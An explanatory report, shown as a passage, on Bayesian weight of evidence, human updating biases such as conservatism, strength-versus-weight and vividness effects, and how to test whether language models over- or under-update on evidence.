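# Do language models confuse how persuasive evidence sounds with how much it should count?

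## Strength, weight and persuasiveness of evidence

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text and answer questions. People now routinely include evidence with their questions, such as a news report or the summary of a clinical trial, and the model's answer often shifts in response. Statisticians have long studied how far evidence should shift a belief, and psychologists have spent decades studying how far it actually shifts people's beliefs. Here, a model's "belief" means the probability it gives to a claim, whether or not the model has an inner life.

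Suppose someone wants to know whether a herbal tablet relieves back pain. A neighbour describes how twenty years of pain vanished within a week of the first dose, and remembers the date, the brand and what the doctor said. In a trial with 2,000 patients, 52% of those who took the tablet improved, compared with 51% of those who took a dummy pill. The neighbour's story is more vivid than the trial, but back pain comes and goes unaided, and people whose tablets did nothing seldom talk about it, so a story like this would be fairly likely to turn up whether or not the tablet works. The trial all but rules out a large effect. A reader who comes away believing in the tablet has confused how convincing the evidence sounds with how much it should count. Testing whether language models make the same mistake first requires a definition of how much evidence should count.

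### Bayes' rule in odds form

In probability theory, the *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing new evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The change from prior to posterior is the *update*, which has a direction and a size.

The arithmetic is simplest in *odds*: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1−p). A probability of 1/2 makes odds of 1, 2/3 makes odds of 2, and 9/10 makes odds of 9. The evidence comes in through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. Bayes' rule is then

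P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The proof is short. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H) × P(E | H), and it also equals P(E) × P(H | E). The same goes for not-H. Divide the equation for H by the equation for not-H, and P(E) cancels.

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, where Turing used the rule in this form. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good could not see how anything could matter to the force of evidence except its probability given guilt and its probability given innocence. By this standard, the length, eloquence or surprisingness of a piece of evidence counts only if it makes those two probabilities differ.

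Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Adding the log of the likelihood ratio to the *log-odds* before the evidence, log(p/(1−p)), gives the log-odds after it. A given piece of evidence changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the belief started, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A likelihood ratio of 3 moves a belief from 0.50 to 0.75 but only from 0.90 to 0.96. The log of the likelihood ratio, called *evidential value* here, is therefore a natural measure of how much a piece of evidence should count. Turing measured it in bans, one ban being a factor of ten, and in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Good thought a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest step that human judgement can notice.

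Separate pieces of evidence add up on the log scale if they are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, each new piece counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. Using the same piece of evidence a second time adds nothing, as Good (2003) noted in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, because its likelihood ratio is then 1. If ten newspapers copy one agency report, and would have copied it whether it was true or false, they count only as much as that one report.

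### Three tosses and seventeen

A coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Three tosses give three heads. How probable is it now that the coin favours heads?

If the coin favours heads, three heads in a row have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If it favours tails, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The likelihood ratio is 0.216/0.064, which is 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4. The prior odds were 1, so the posterior odds are also 3.4, and the posterior probability is 3.4/4.4, or 0.77.

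A second coin of the same kind lands heads 10 times and tails 7 times in 17 tosses. The probability of exactly ten heads is about 0.193 if the coin favours heads and 0.057 if it favours tails, so the ratio is again 3.4 and the posterior again 0.77. The posterior depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, because each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Here seven of the heads cancel the seven tails, leaving three heads.

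| Heads minus tails | Samples with that difference | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3, 3 of 5, 5 of 9, 9 of 17 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 6 of 9, 10 of 17 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 of 5, 7 of 9, 11 of 17, 19 of 33 | 7.6 | 0.88 |

These samples come from *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report that includes a draft paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin. The students they tested felt much surer after three heads in three than after ten in seventeen, presumably because an unbroken run of heads looks like proof and a ten-to-seven split looks like weak evidence.

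The draft splits the evidence into parts that explain the pull. With h heads and t tails in n tosses,

log likelihood ratio = n × (h − t)/n × log 1.5

The middle factor is the *strength* of the evidence, or how extreme or one-sided it is. It is 1 for the clean sweep and 3/17 (about 0.18) for the longer run. The number of tosses, n, is the *weight*, or how reliable the evidence is. The last factor depends only on how far apart the two hypotheses are. Strength times weight is 3 in both cases, so neither factor alone gives the evidential value.

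The exact tie between the two runs depends on this pair of hypotheses, because a sample has evidential value only relative to a rival claim. If the 60% coin is compared with a fair coin instead, three heads in three tosses give a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and ten in seventeen give only 1.3.

Good gives a more startling example. An urn holds 100 balls, some black and some white, and a gambler draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After 90,000 draws, 45,300 have been black. If the urn holds fifty of each colour, a result this far from half turns up less than 5% of the time, so by convention it counts as "statistically significant" evidence against an even urn. But the number of black balls must be a whole number, so the closest alternative on that side is 51. An urn with 51 black balls would be expected to give 45,900 black draws, which is further from 45,300 than the 45,000 expected from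 an even urn. The evidence favours the even urn over this alternative by about 400 to 1, so a reader who relies only on the word "significant" updates in the wrong direction.

### Two confusions

Outside games of chance, weight depends on the accuracy of the source as well as the amount of evidence. In Tversky's example of a letter of recommendation, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible its writer is. Suppose one referee calls 80% of good candidates "outstanding" and 20% of the others. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a more generous colleague uses it for 80% of good candidates and 70% of the others, the ratio is only 1.14, and the word should barely change the reader's opinion of a candidate. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) noted in *A Treatise on Probability* that two witnesses' reports with identical wording need not strengthen a conclusion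 equally, since one witness may be more expert or more intelligent.

A reader can therefore give too much importance to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. Both are relevant to what is true. The warm letter is more favorable evidence than a lukewarm one from the same writer, but the reader makes a mistake in how they combine warmth with credibility.

*Persuasiveness* is how convincing evidence sounds because of the confidence, detail or vividness of the telling, apart from what the evidence shows. Someone can write up the same trial, with the same numbers, in flat prose or in vivid, confident prose. If the wording carries no information about whether the treatment works, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader should have the same degree of belief in the treatment after reading either version.

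Misjudging sample size and being swayed by style are separate faults, and a model could have either one without the other. It might ignore style and still treat three tosses as better evidence than seventeen, or it might handle sample sizes perfectly but change its belief whenever the author sounds certain. The two faults also need different tests. If an experimenter raises the sample size and keeps the proportion of heads the same, the model's belief should change by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Changing only the tone should, in the simple case, leave the belief the same.

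But confidence can be real evidence. Suppose witnesses speak confidently 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. Hearing such a witness speak confidently doubles the odds that the testimony is correct, on top of any support from its content. If witnesses speak confidently 80% of the time whether they are right or wrong, their confidence is not evidence. Detail works in a similar way, since a person who was in the room can usually supply more of it, though a practised liar can too. Good's standard already covers these cases, because the probability of a confident manner may or may not depend on whether the claim is true.

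If careful authors in some field write more confidently when their results are stronger, a model that has learned this pattern is right to give confident claims a little more weight. This makes it harder to show that a model is wrongly swayed by style. The model is making a mistake only if either tone and accuracy are unrelated in the case at hand and it has some way to know this, or it gives tone more weight than the real relation could justify.

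### Why the right direction is not enough

Checking only whether a model's belief rises after evidence for a claim and falls after evidence against it is not enough, because a model can pass every time and still be useless at judging how much the evidence should count.

If a claim has a prior of 0.50, a rumour in its favour with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should raise the belief to 0.55, and a good trial with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise it to 0.95. A model that moves to 0.75 in both cases updates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. It *over-updates* on the rumour, moving further than the evidence justifies, and *under-updates* on the trial, moving less far than the evidence justifies (the older psychological literature calls this second error conservatism). The errors can be larger when the model combines several pieces of evidence. Suppose it triples the odds for each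 item in favour of the claim and divides them by three for each item against. Three independent rumours in favour then take it to 0.96, higher than the trial alone should, when they justify only 0.63. If the trial favours the claim and an equally weak rumour goes against it, the model returns to 0.50, when the correct answer is 0.94.

"Right direction" means the direction the evidence favours, which may not be the direction of the truth. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time will still produce more tails than heads in three tosses about 35% of the time. In those cases, anyone who reasons correctly from the tosses moves away from the truth. Larger bodies of evidence can also yield much less than expected. Good reports a theorem of Turing's for evidential values that follow a bell curve. If an investigation can expect to yield 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a likelihood ratio of 40,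 there is still about one chance in six that it yields less than 4, a ratio of only 2.5. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". Tests of a model should therefore score an update against what the evidence justified, because whether the claim later turned out true can be badly misleading over a handful of cases.

### What a probability leaves out

The posterior was 0.77 after three tosses and also after seventeen, so the number alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. Keynes called this missing quantity the weight of an argument. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In Keynes's metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

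*A Treatise on Probability* compares two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls. The other holds them in unknown proportion, with no reason to expect one colour over the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for each urn, but the first probability rests on more evidence. Keynes admitted he was unsure how much this difference mattered in practice.

It matters at least for updating. Draw a white ball from the first urn, put it back, and the chance of white on the next draw is still 1/2. Do the same with the second urn, and if it is large and every proportion was equally likely at the outset, the chance of white goes up to about 2/3. Two beliefs with the same probability respond quite differently to the same observation. (For the coin with only two possible biases there is no such difference. The belief of 0.77 after three tosses and the belief of 0.77 after seventeen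 will move by exactly the same amount on the next toss.)

Good used nearly the same phrase, "weight of evidence", for the log of the likelihood ratio, the quantity defined above as evidential value. By that measure the two runs of tosses have equal weight, about 5.3 decibans each, but by Keynes's measure the longer run has more. In the published discussion of Good's 1985 paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Good's quantity does not serve Keynes's purpose, which Seidenfeld took to be deciding when there is enough evidence to stop looking and act. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, complains that such differences in terminology are found throughout the literature, and uses "weight" for the quantity and credibility of the evidence. This report uses "weight" in the same sense, which is close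 to Tversky and Griffin's usage. Where a paper follows Good, its "weight of evidence" means what this report calls evidential value.

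## What experiments on people found

### Moving the right way but too little

In the early 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, began to compare how people revise their beliefs in light of new evidence with how they should under Bayes' rule. The United States Air Force paid for the work, and Edwards had military command systems in mind. These systems had sophisticated ways to gather and display information, but commanders still had to work out what it meant, and hardly anyone had measured how well people do this.

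*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early version of what became the standard experiment, which uses poker chips. There are ten bags of 100 chips. Some bags hold 70 red chips and 30 blue, the rest hold 30 red and 70 blue, and the participants know how many bags of each kind there are. The experimenter picks a bag and draws twenty chips from it, showing each one and putting it back before drawing the next. After each chip, the participant states the probability that the bag is mostly red.

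As with the coin tosses, each draw multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed number, here 70/30, or 2.33. If the two kinds of bag are equally common, then after fourteen reds and six blues, a typical result for a mostly red bag, the correct probability that the bag is mostly red is 0.999. The five students who took part adjusted their estimates in the right direction, and most were very consistent. But where Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, they answered between 0.80 and 0.90.

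Their answers closely matched a simple formula, as if they raised every likelihood ratio to a power below one before multiplying the odds by it. With a power of one third, for example, it takes three chips to move someone as far as one chip should. In a follow-up with fifteen students, the power was between 0.15 and 0.31 for the five who gave probabilities, about 0.31 for a group who said their odds aloud, and 0.35 for a group who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The scale made some difference, but most of the shortfall from one remained.

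*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments of this kind. People were equally conservative whatever the starting probabilities and however much data they had seen, but they were less conservative when each chip was less informative. Payment for accuracy helped people learn and made their answers more alike. Their answers were closest to Bayes' rule under a payment scheme that rewarded exaggeration, though under that scheme they often overshot.

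Edwards had also noticed an exception when the information was nearly worthless: people's answers were then usually more extreme than Bayes' rule allows. Psychologists gave this little attention at the time.

### Ignoring sample size and base rates

A few years later, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported what looked like the opposite fault. In *Subjective Probability* (1972), they told students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, with about 55 such days against 25, because the share of boys tends to stray further from half in small samples. But 53 of the 95 students thought the numbers would be about the same, and the others split evenly between the two hospitals.

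*On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) describes an experiment in which students read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. That difference should multiply the odds that any given person is an engineer by 5.4, yet the two groups gave nearly the same answers. One sketch fitted both professions equally well, so it gave no evidence for either. Both groups put the chance that this person was an engineer at 50%, although people who saw no sketch correctly used the 30% or the 70%.

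Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by resemblance, such as how much a description of someone sounds like an engineer or how much a sample looks like its population. Resemblance does not depend on the size of the sample, the reliability of the description or how common engineers are, so people who judge this way ignore all three. They should therefore jump to conclusions, but Edwards's students had hardly revised their estimates.

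### Strength counts for more than sample size

Tversky and Griffin proposed that both results come from a single habit, which is that people attend to the strength of evidence and not enough to its weight. They published this account in 1992, but the figures below come from the 1990 draft.

Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin on its edge. Spun coins favour one side because of slight imperfections in the rim, and the students knew that this one landed on its favoured side three times in five. They did not know which side that was. Each student judged twelve samples, all with a majority of heads, and stated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones won $20. These were the median answers, arranged by the number of spins and by what Bayes' rule gives:

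| Spins | Correct answer 60% | Correct answer 77% | Correct answer 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 85% | – |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 55% | 66.9% | 77% |
| 17 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| 33 | – | – | 60% |

A student who followed Bayes' rule would give the same answer in every row of a column, but the students' actual answers fell steeply as the number of spins rose. They were too sure after three spins and not nearly sure enough after seventeen, switching from overconfidence to underconfidence somewhere between five and nine.

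To measure the two influences separately, Tversky and Griffin used the fact that the correct log-odds equal log 1.5 times strength times sample size. Taking logarithms once more turns this product into a sum:

log(log-odds) = constant + a × log(strength) + b × log(sample size)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, a and b are both 1. The students' answers gave a = 1.0 and b = 0.17. Doubling the number of spins while keeping the same share of heads should double the log-odds, but with b at 0.17 it raises them by only an eighth. The equation fitted the median answers closely (a multiple correlation of 0.98). However, the students never saw a long run with a large majority, so these coefficients don't show how they would have treated evidence that was both extreme and plentiful.

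This account reconciles the older findings. Edwards had shown people long series of chips with moderate majorities, where strength is low and weight is high, so neglecting weight makes people underconfident. Kahneman and Tversky had asked about fairly large effects in small samples, where the same neglect makes people overconfident.

A cruder reading of the table is that many of the students may simply have reported the share of heads they saw. For ten heads in seventeen, the share is 59% and the median answer was 59.5%. The median is within two and a half points of the share for nine of the twelve samples. The main exceptions are the two unbroken runs, where the share is 100% and few people would claim certainty. Edwards found the same habit in a task with 60–40 bags, where seven of the ten students who gave odds just stated the ratio of red to blue chips so far. Someone who answers this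 way gives sample size no weight, which is not far from a coefficient of 0.17.

The draft extends the argument to base rates. Forty students saw samples of ten spins and estimated the chance that the coin was biased towards heads, this time knowing how common such coins were. When one coin in ten was biased towards heads and nine spins came up heads, the median answer was 85% and the correct one 74%. When nine coins in ten were biased towards heads and the sample split five to five, the median answer was 60%. The correct answer was 90%, because an even split is no evidence either way. A regression gave the sample a coefficient of 0.82 and the prior 0.35, but the two should have been equal. Grether (1980), whose regression with separate coefficients for prior and evidence is now standard, had already found that both experts and non-experts underweight the prior.

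Fifty more students were told that a coin had landed heads nine times in twelve spins, and they estimated the probability that it was a coin that lands heads 60% of the time rather than another kind. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer was 99.8%, but the median answer was only 80%. The students considered how well the result fitted the 60% coin and largely ignored how badly it fitted the alternative.

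### The system behind the signal

That last result involves the process that produces the sample as well as the sample itself. Cade Massey and George Wu (2005) studied this in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Their participants watched a series of red and blue balls and judged whether the source had switched from a mostly red regime to a mostly blue one. They knew how often such switches happen and how reliably the colours indicate the regime.

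Suppose a switch between regimes has a 2% chance and each regime produces its own colour 60% of the time. One blue ball then raises the probability of a switch from 2% to 3%. If a switch has a 20% chance and each regime produces its own colour 90% of the time, one blue ball raises the probability from 20% to 69%. Someone who thinks mainly about the blue ball will give answers that are too close together, too high in the first case and too low in the second. Massey and Wu found this pattern and called the fault *system neglect*. People overreacted most often in stable systems with noisy signals and underreacted most often in unstable systems with precise ones.

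In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed participants just one card, drawn from either a green or a purple deck, and asked how probable it was that the deck was green. The green deck held more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck held more diamonds than spades. By changing the make-up of the decks, the experimenters could make a spade anything from very weak to nearly conclusive evidence for the green deck. They had noticed that in some 500 earlier experimental conditions of this type, every signal had been right at least 60% of the time. Psychologists had therefore tested only fairly strong evidence when they concluded that people normally underreact.

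With 500 participants and a wider range of decks, the error changed sign. People underreacted to cards that were right two thirds of the time or more, and overreacted to cards that were right less than 60% of the time. They treated the very weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The version of the paper that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler circulated in March 2023 gives a formula for the average response:

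perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

"Strength" here means the size of the log likelihood ratio, so it corresponds to evidential value. By this formula, a card that justifies a probability of 0.90 produces an answer of 0.83, and one that justifies 0.80 produces 0.76. Answers are too low when the card justifies more than 0.64 and too high when it justifies between 0.50 and 0.64. A card that justifies 0.51, for example, produces 0.52. Someone who misjudged twenty such cards this way and then combined them correctly would reach 0.82 when the evidence justifies 0.69. People do not usually reach 0.82, because they also underreact to the number of signals.

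The explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough sense of how strong it is. Someone who knows their estimate is rough does well to move it towards a middling value, which leads them to overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. If this is right, the pattern should be strongest in people with the roughest sense of evidence strength. Augenblick and colleagues found it stronger in participants whose answers varied more, who had less practice at the task, or who said they were unsure of their answers.

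In a related study outside the laboratory, five hundred basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Nobody knows the correct probability in a real market, so the economists used a property of correct beliefs. On average, the squared movement of a belief must equal the fall in its uncertainty, measured as p(1−p). If a belief moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, its squared movement is 0.09 and its uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. Betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events moved too much while the result was still far off, and too little near the end. In about twenty years of data, prices of options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much until about two weeks before expiry, after which the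 excess disappeared or reversed.

### Is conservatism a fault of reasoning?

Psychologists argued for years about whether Edwards's students misjudged how informative each chip was but combined those judgments correctly, or understood each chip but combined the chips badly. Several experiments favoured the second explanation. When people judged only the likelihood ratio of each item and a machine multiplied the ratios, the result was closer to Bayes' rule than the same people's own final odds.

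In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, Du Charme (1969) suspected that people might reason well from evidence but be reluctant to state extreme numbers. Twenty-six students saw a series of heights that came either from American men or from American women, and gave odds on a scale that ran up to a million to one. A height of 68 inches favours men by about 6 to 1, and one of 70 inches by about 27 to 1. The students' odds were close to correct when the correct odds were within 10 to 1 either way, but not extreme enough beyond that. This was true whether the odds came from one telling height or several weaker ones. The result counts against the idea that people cannot combine evidence, because a single height seen at even odds leaves nothing to combine.

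But when Du Charme told the students that the odds were 100 to 1 before they had seen any heights, they updated well until the odds reached nearly 1,000 to 1. If they had simply been avoiding large numbers, they would have done badly from the start. Instead, they resisted moving far from their starting odds, and it is not obvious that this is only a matter of how people use a scale.

A more charitable explanation is that participants did not fully trust the experimenter. A Bayesian who suspects that the draws are not random should update less on them. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, point out that the draws in these studies were often not random, because the experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch and pick the planned colour. In one of Edwards's own experiments, the sequences were fixed in advance and the experimenter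 only pretended to draw them.

Distrust weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. Suppose one chip in ten is shown without regard to the bag and is equally likely to be either colour. For a 60–40 bag, the likelihood ratio of a chip drops only from 1.5 to 1.44, but for a 99–1 bag it drops from 99 to 16. Mild distrust therefore explains well why conservatism grows as the chips become more informative, but it explains the size of the effect less well. To act as if the likelihood ratio were raised to the power of 0.31 with 70–30 bags, people would have to suspect that two chips in three were uninformative.

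Distrust and a dislike of extreme numbers can't explain why people overreact to a nearly worthless card, since both would only make people react less. The imprecise sense of informativeness that Augenblick and colleagues propose can explain responses to both weak and strong cards. But if people misjudged only the total value of the evidence, they would give the same answer after three heads in three spins as after ten in seventeen, and the median answers were 85% and 59.5%. The strength and weight account fits this result better, although Tversky and Griffin did not try to explain why strength dominates. System neglect also predicts that making a source more reliable should move people less than making the signal more striking, even if the two changes raise the likelihood ratio equally.

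How much strength and weight count also depends on how people express a belief. In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac (2014) used two simple perceptual tasks and separately varied the proportion of evidence (its strength) and the amount (its weight). Strength and weight counted about equally in how fast people chose, but strength counted for too much in how confident they said they were. Part of the imbalance may therefore arise when people turn an impression into a number.

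### Stories and vivid detail

A separate question is whether vivid presentation changes belief when the contents of the evidence stay the same. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982) reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little support for the common view that vivid information persuades better than dull information.

Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments comparing stories with statistics in a meta-analysis, *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on what people intended to do, so stories had no general advantage. These comparisons also change the content along with the style, since one patient's story and a table of 2,000 patients are different evidence.

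Stories seem to affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann measured people's beliefs right after they received information and again a day later. By then, the effect of a statistic had faded by 73% on average, and the effect of a story by 32%. Much of the power of anecdotes may come from people remembering the story after they have forgotten the number.

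Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested the narrower question of whether irrelevant details change people's beliefs. One group tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues named a suspect and were real evidence. Others described the investigation and were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so their likelihood ratio was 1. The participants had the probabilities they needed to know this. A second group read the same story with the message "no new information" in place of the irrelevant clues. A third group faced the same problem with coloured balls and urns, where white balls were the irrelevant signal.

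| Version | Share of irrelevant signals after which people changed their answer | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76.3% | 0.142 |
| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 0.103 |
| Story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 0.051 |

Surprisingly, the clues very often moved people's estimates back to exactly 0.5, even when earlier evidence had pointed strongly one way. They did not pull people towards either suspect. About 37% of participants in the story version followed a rule of this kind, compared with 22% in the urn version and 9% in the plain-message version. The students in 1973 who responded to a meaningless sketch with an estimate of 50% had done much the same, as had Tversky and Griffin's students, who lowered their estimate from 90% to 60% after seeing an even split of spins.

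Earlier work on this *dilution effect* is mixed. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that uninformative samples pulled judgements towards 0.5, but participants in a later urn study by LaBella and Koehler (2004) largely ignored such samples. In legal settings, vivid but formally irrelevant material has sometimes swayed judgements. Presentation therefore affects people in some settings, but not consistently enough to assume that a language model must share the effect because it learned from human writing.

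### Patterns to look for in a model

A tester can turn these findings into comparisons that change one thing at a time.

| What the tester changes | Correct response | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| More observations with a smaller majority, same likelihood ratio | No change | Become less sure |
| More observations, same share in favour | Log-odds grow in step with the number | Hardly move, and stay near the share itself |
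| A single item, from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive | Log-odds move by the log of the likelihood ratio | Move too far at the weak end and not far enough at the strong end |
| The base rate or the accuracy of the source, same signal | The posterior shifts accordingly | Shift too little |
| An irrelevant or evenly balanced item added to earlier evidence | No change | Drift or jump back towards 0.5 |
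| Livelier wording, same contents | No change, if the wording carries no information | Sometimes move, often not |

Some of the explanations for people's errors can mislead someone testing a model. A model that simply repeats the observed proportion will look well calibrated on any sample where that proportion is close to the right answer, as four heads in five (80%) is to 77%. Samples such as 19 heads in 33 reveal the error, because the proportion is 58% and the correct answer is 88%. A model may also have learned from its training text that puzzles about coins and urns are often tricks, or that people seldom state odds of 1,000 to 1, and either would look like conservatism. The advantage that stories gain over statistics overnight in people should not appear when the model's context still contains both as it answers.

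## Setting up a test: the standard of comparison and the question asked

A tester has to know how much a model should have changed its belief before concluding that it changed too much. For coin flips, Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a news report or the summary of a trial, nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio, so the tester has to use a less informative standard. The tester must also decide how to ask the model what it believes, because the same model can seem to change its belief a lot or a little depending on how the question is asked.

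### Standards that give a size

The strictest test gives the model the prior and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, which is everything it needs to work out the posterior. Problems about coins, urns or witnesses of stated accuracy can all be set up this way. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built a more elaborate test that no model could have seen in its training text. They made up five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six experiments, gave the models all the probabilities and some experimental results, and asked how likely each class was. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the newer ones often correctly identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that would not have shown up if the test had asked only for the most likely class.

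With reasoning switched on, the best models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly slips in arithmetic. This points to the weakness of exact tests, which is that a model can recognise a probability exercise and calculate the answer. Its success is only weak evidence of how it would weigh a newspaper story. An exact test also needs evidence of several strengths, because Augenblick and colleagues found that people's errors change direction between weak and strong signals. The measure of error should show that direction. Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ but does not by itself show whether a model over-updated or under-updated.

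The outcomes of real questions can also serve as a standard. If a model gives many claims a probability of 0.77 after reading the evidence, about 77% of them should turn out true. But with 100 such claims, chance alone typically shifts the share by four points either way, so it takes several hundred to show reliably that a model gives 0.85 when it should give 0.77. Outcomes also test only the model's final probabilities, not how much it changed them in response to the evidence. A model that learned most of the answers in training can score well without using the evidence at all.

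Researchers can judge belief updates over many cases without knowing the right answers. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved the property later applied to betting prices, that the squared movement of a correct belief equals, on average, the fall in its uncertainty. This follows from the fact that rational people cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move, because if they expected to be surer of something tomorrow, they would already be surer of it today. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether this holds for language models by regressing the update on the prior. The slope should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which means the model's existing beliefs are becoming entrenched. A negative slope suggests that the model overreacts to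 new evidence.

These tests can't show whether any single update is correct, and they miss some errors. A model that moved from 1/2 to 3/4 every time would pass the movement test, since its squared movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 1/16, even though its next step would be perfectly predictable. The tests also assume that evidence arrives as it would in the world. If an experimenter picks the evidence, beliefs can drift one way even when the model updates correctly.

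Unsteady answers can make a model seem to overreact even when its belief never changes. If each readout of the belief is off by a random amount with variance σ², the squared difference between two successive readouts averages 2σ². Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, added noise to the beliefs of a simulated perfect Bayesian, and both tests wrongly flagged it. Their correction for the movement test uses the fact that when a readout is too high, the step into it is too large and the step out of it is too small. Successive steps therefore tend to cancel out, and the size of this tendency gives an estimate of the noise to subtract. After correction, the simulated Bayesian's scores on both tests were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

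Human forecasts are another possible standard. EvolveCast, a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, had models give a probability before and after a news item and compared them with the Metaculus community's forecasts at the same two times. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, objects that the study did not control whether the news made an outcome more or less likely, and that one item may mix several events. The forecasters may also have been reacting to other news. It is also doubtful that people are a good guide to how much a probability should change. Augenblick and Rabin found that over 3,000 forecasters, working on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, moved their forecasts 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. A crowd's average may be steadier than its members' forecasts, but agreement with it still shows only that a model updates like people, not that it updates correctly.

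When the likelihoods are unknown, a tester can ask the model to estimate them. Suppose a model assigns a claim a prior probability of 0.50, and assigns the evidence a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Its posterior should then be 0.67, so an answer of 0.85 would be inconsistent with its own estimates. Filbry and colleagues applied this standard to Twenty Questions, in which the model guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. With reasoning on, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

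A model can pass a consistency check even if a confident tone leads it to overstate the likelihood ratio, which makes its posterior too high. The scale for the likelihoods matters too. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the evidence looks if the claim is true, and again if it is false. A scale with eleven steps limits how large any update can be, however strong the evidence.

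### Standards that give only an order

A tester often cannot say how much a piece of evidence should count, but can say that it should count more than another piece. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o stronger and weaker versions of evidence for the correct answers to science questions, such as one version from a reputable source and one from an anonymous post. The models' stated confidence was higher after the stronger version. This rules out complete indifference to reliability, but little else. A model would pass whether its stated confidence was 0.80 after the anonymous post and 0.81 after the reputable source, or 0.80 and 0.99.

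The experimenter can also rank the evidence incorrectly. Kim and colleagues counted more detailed evidence as stronger, but detail may add real support or only make the evidence more persuasive. An experimenter who assumes that it adds support can't use the test to tell the two apart.

The strictest ordering is invariance, where a change of wording should not change the belief. Testing it doesn't require likelihoods, only a good argument that the wording is uninformative. But a model that ignores all evidence would pass, so the tester also needs a second test in which the belief should change. A failure also doesn't show which answer was wrong, or whether both were. If a model gives a probability of 0.70 after a plain report and 0.80 after a vivid one, the right answer could be 0.60 or 0.90.

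### A crossed design with coins

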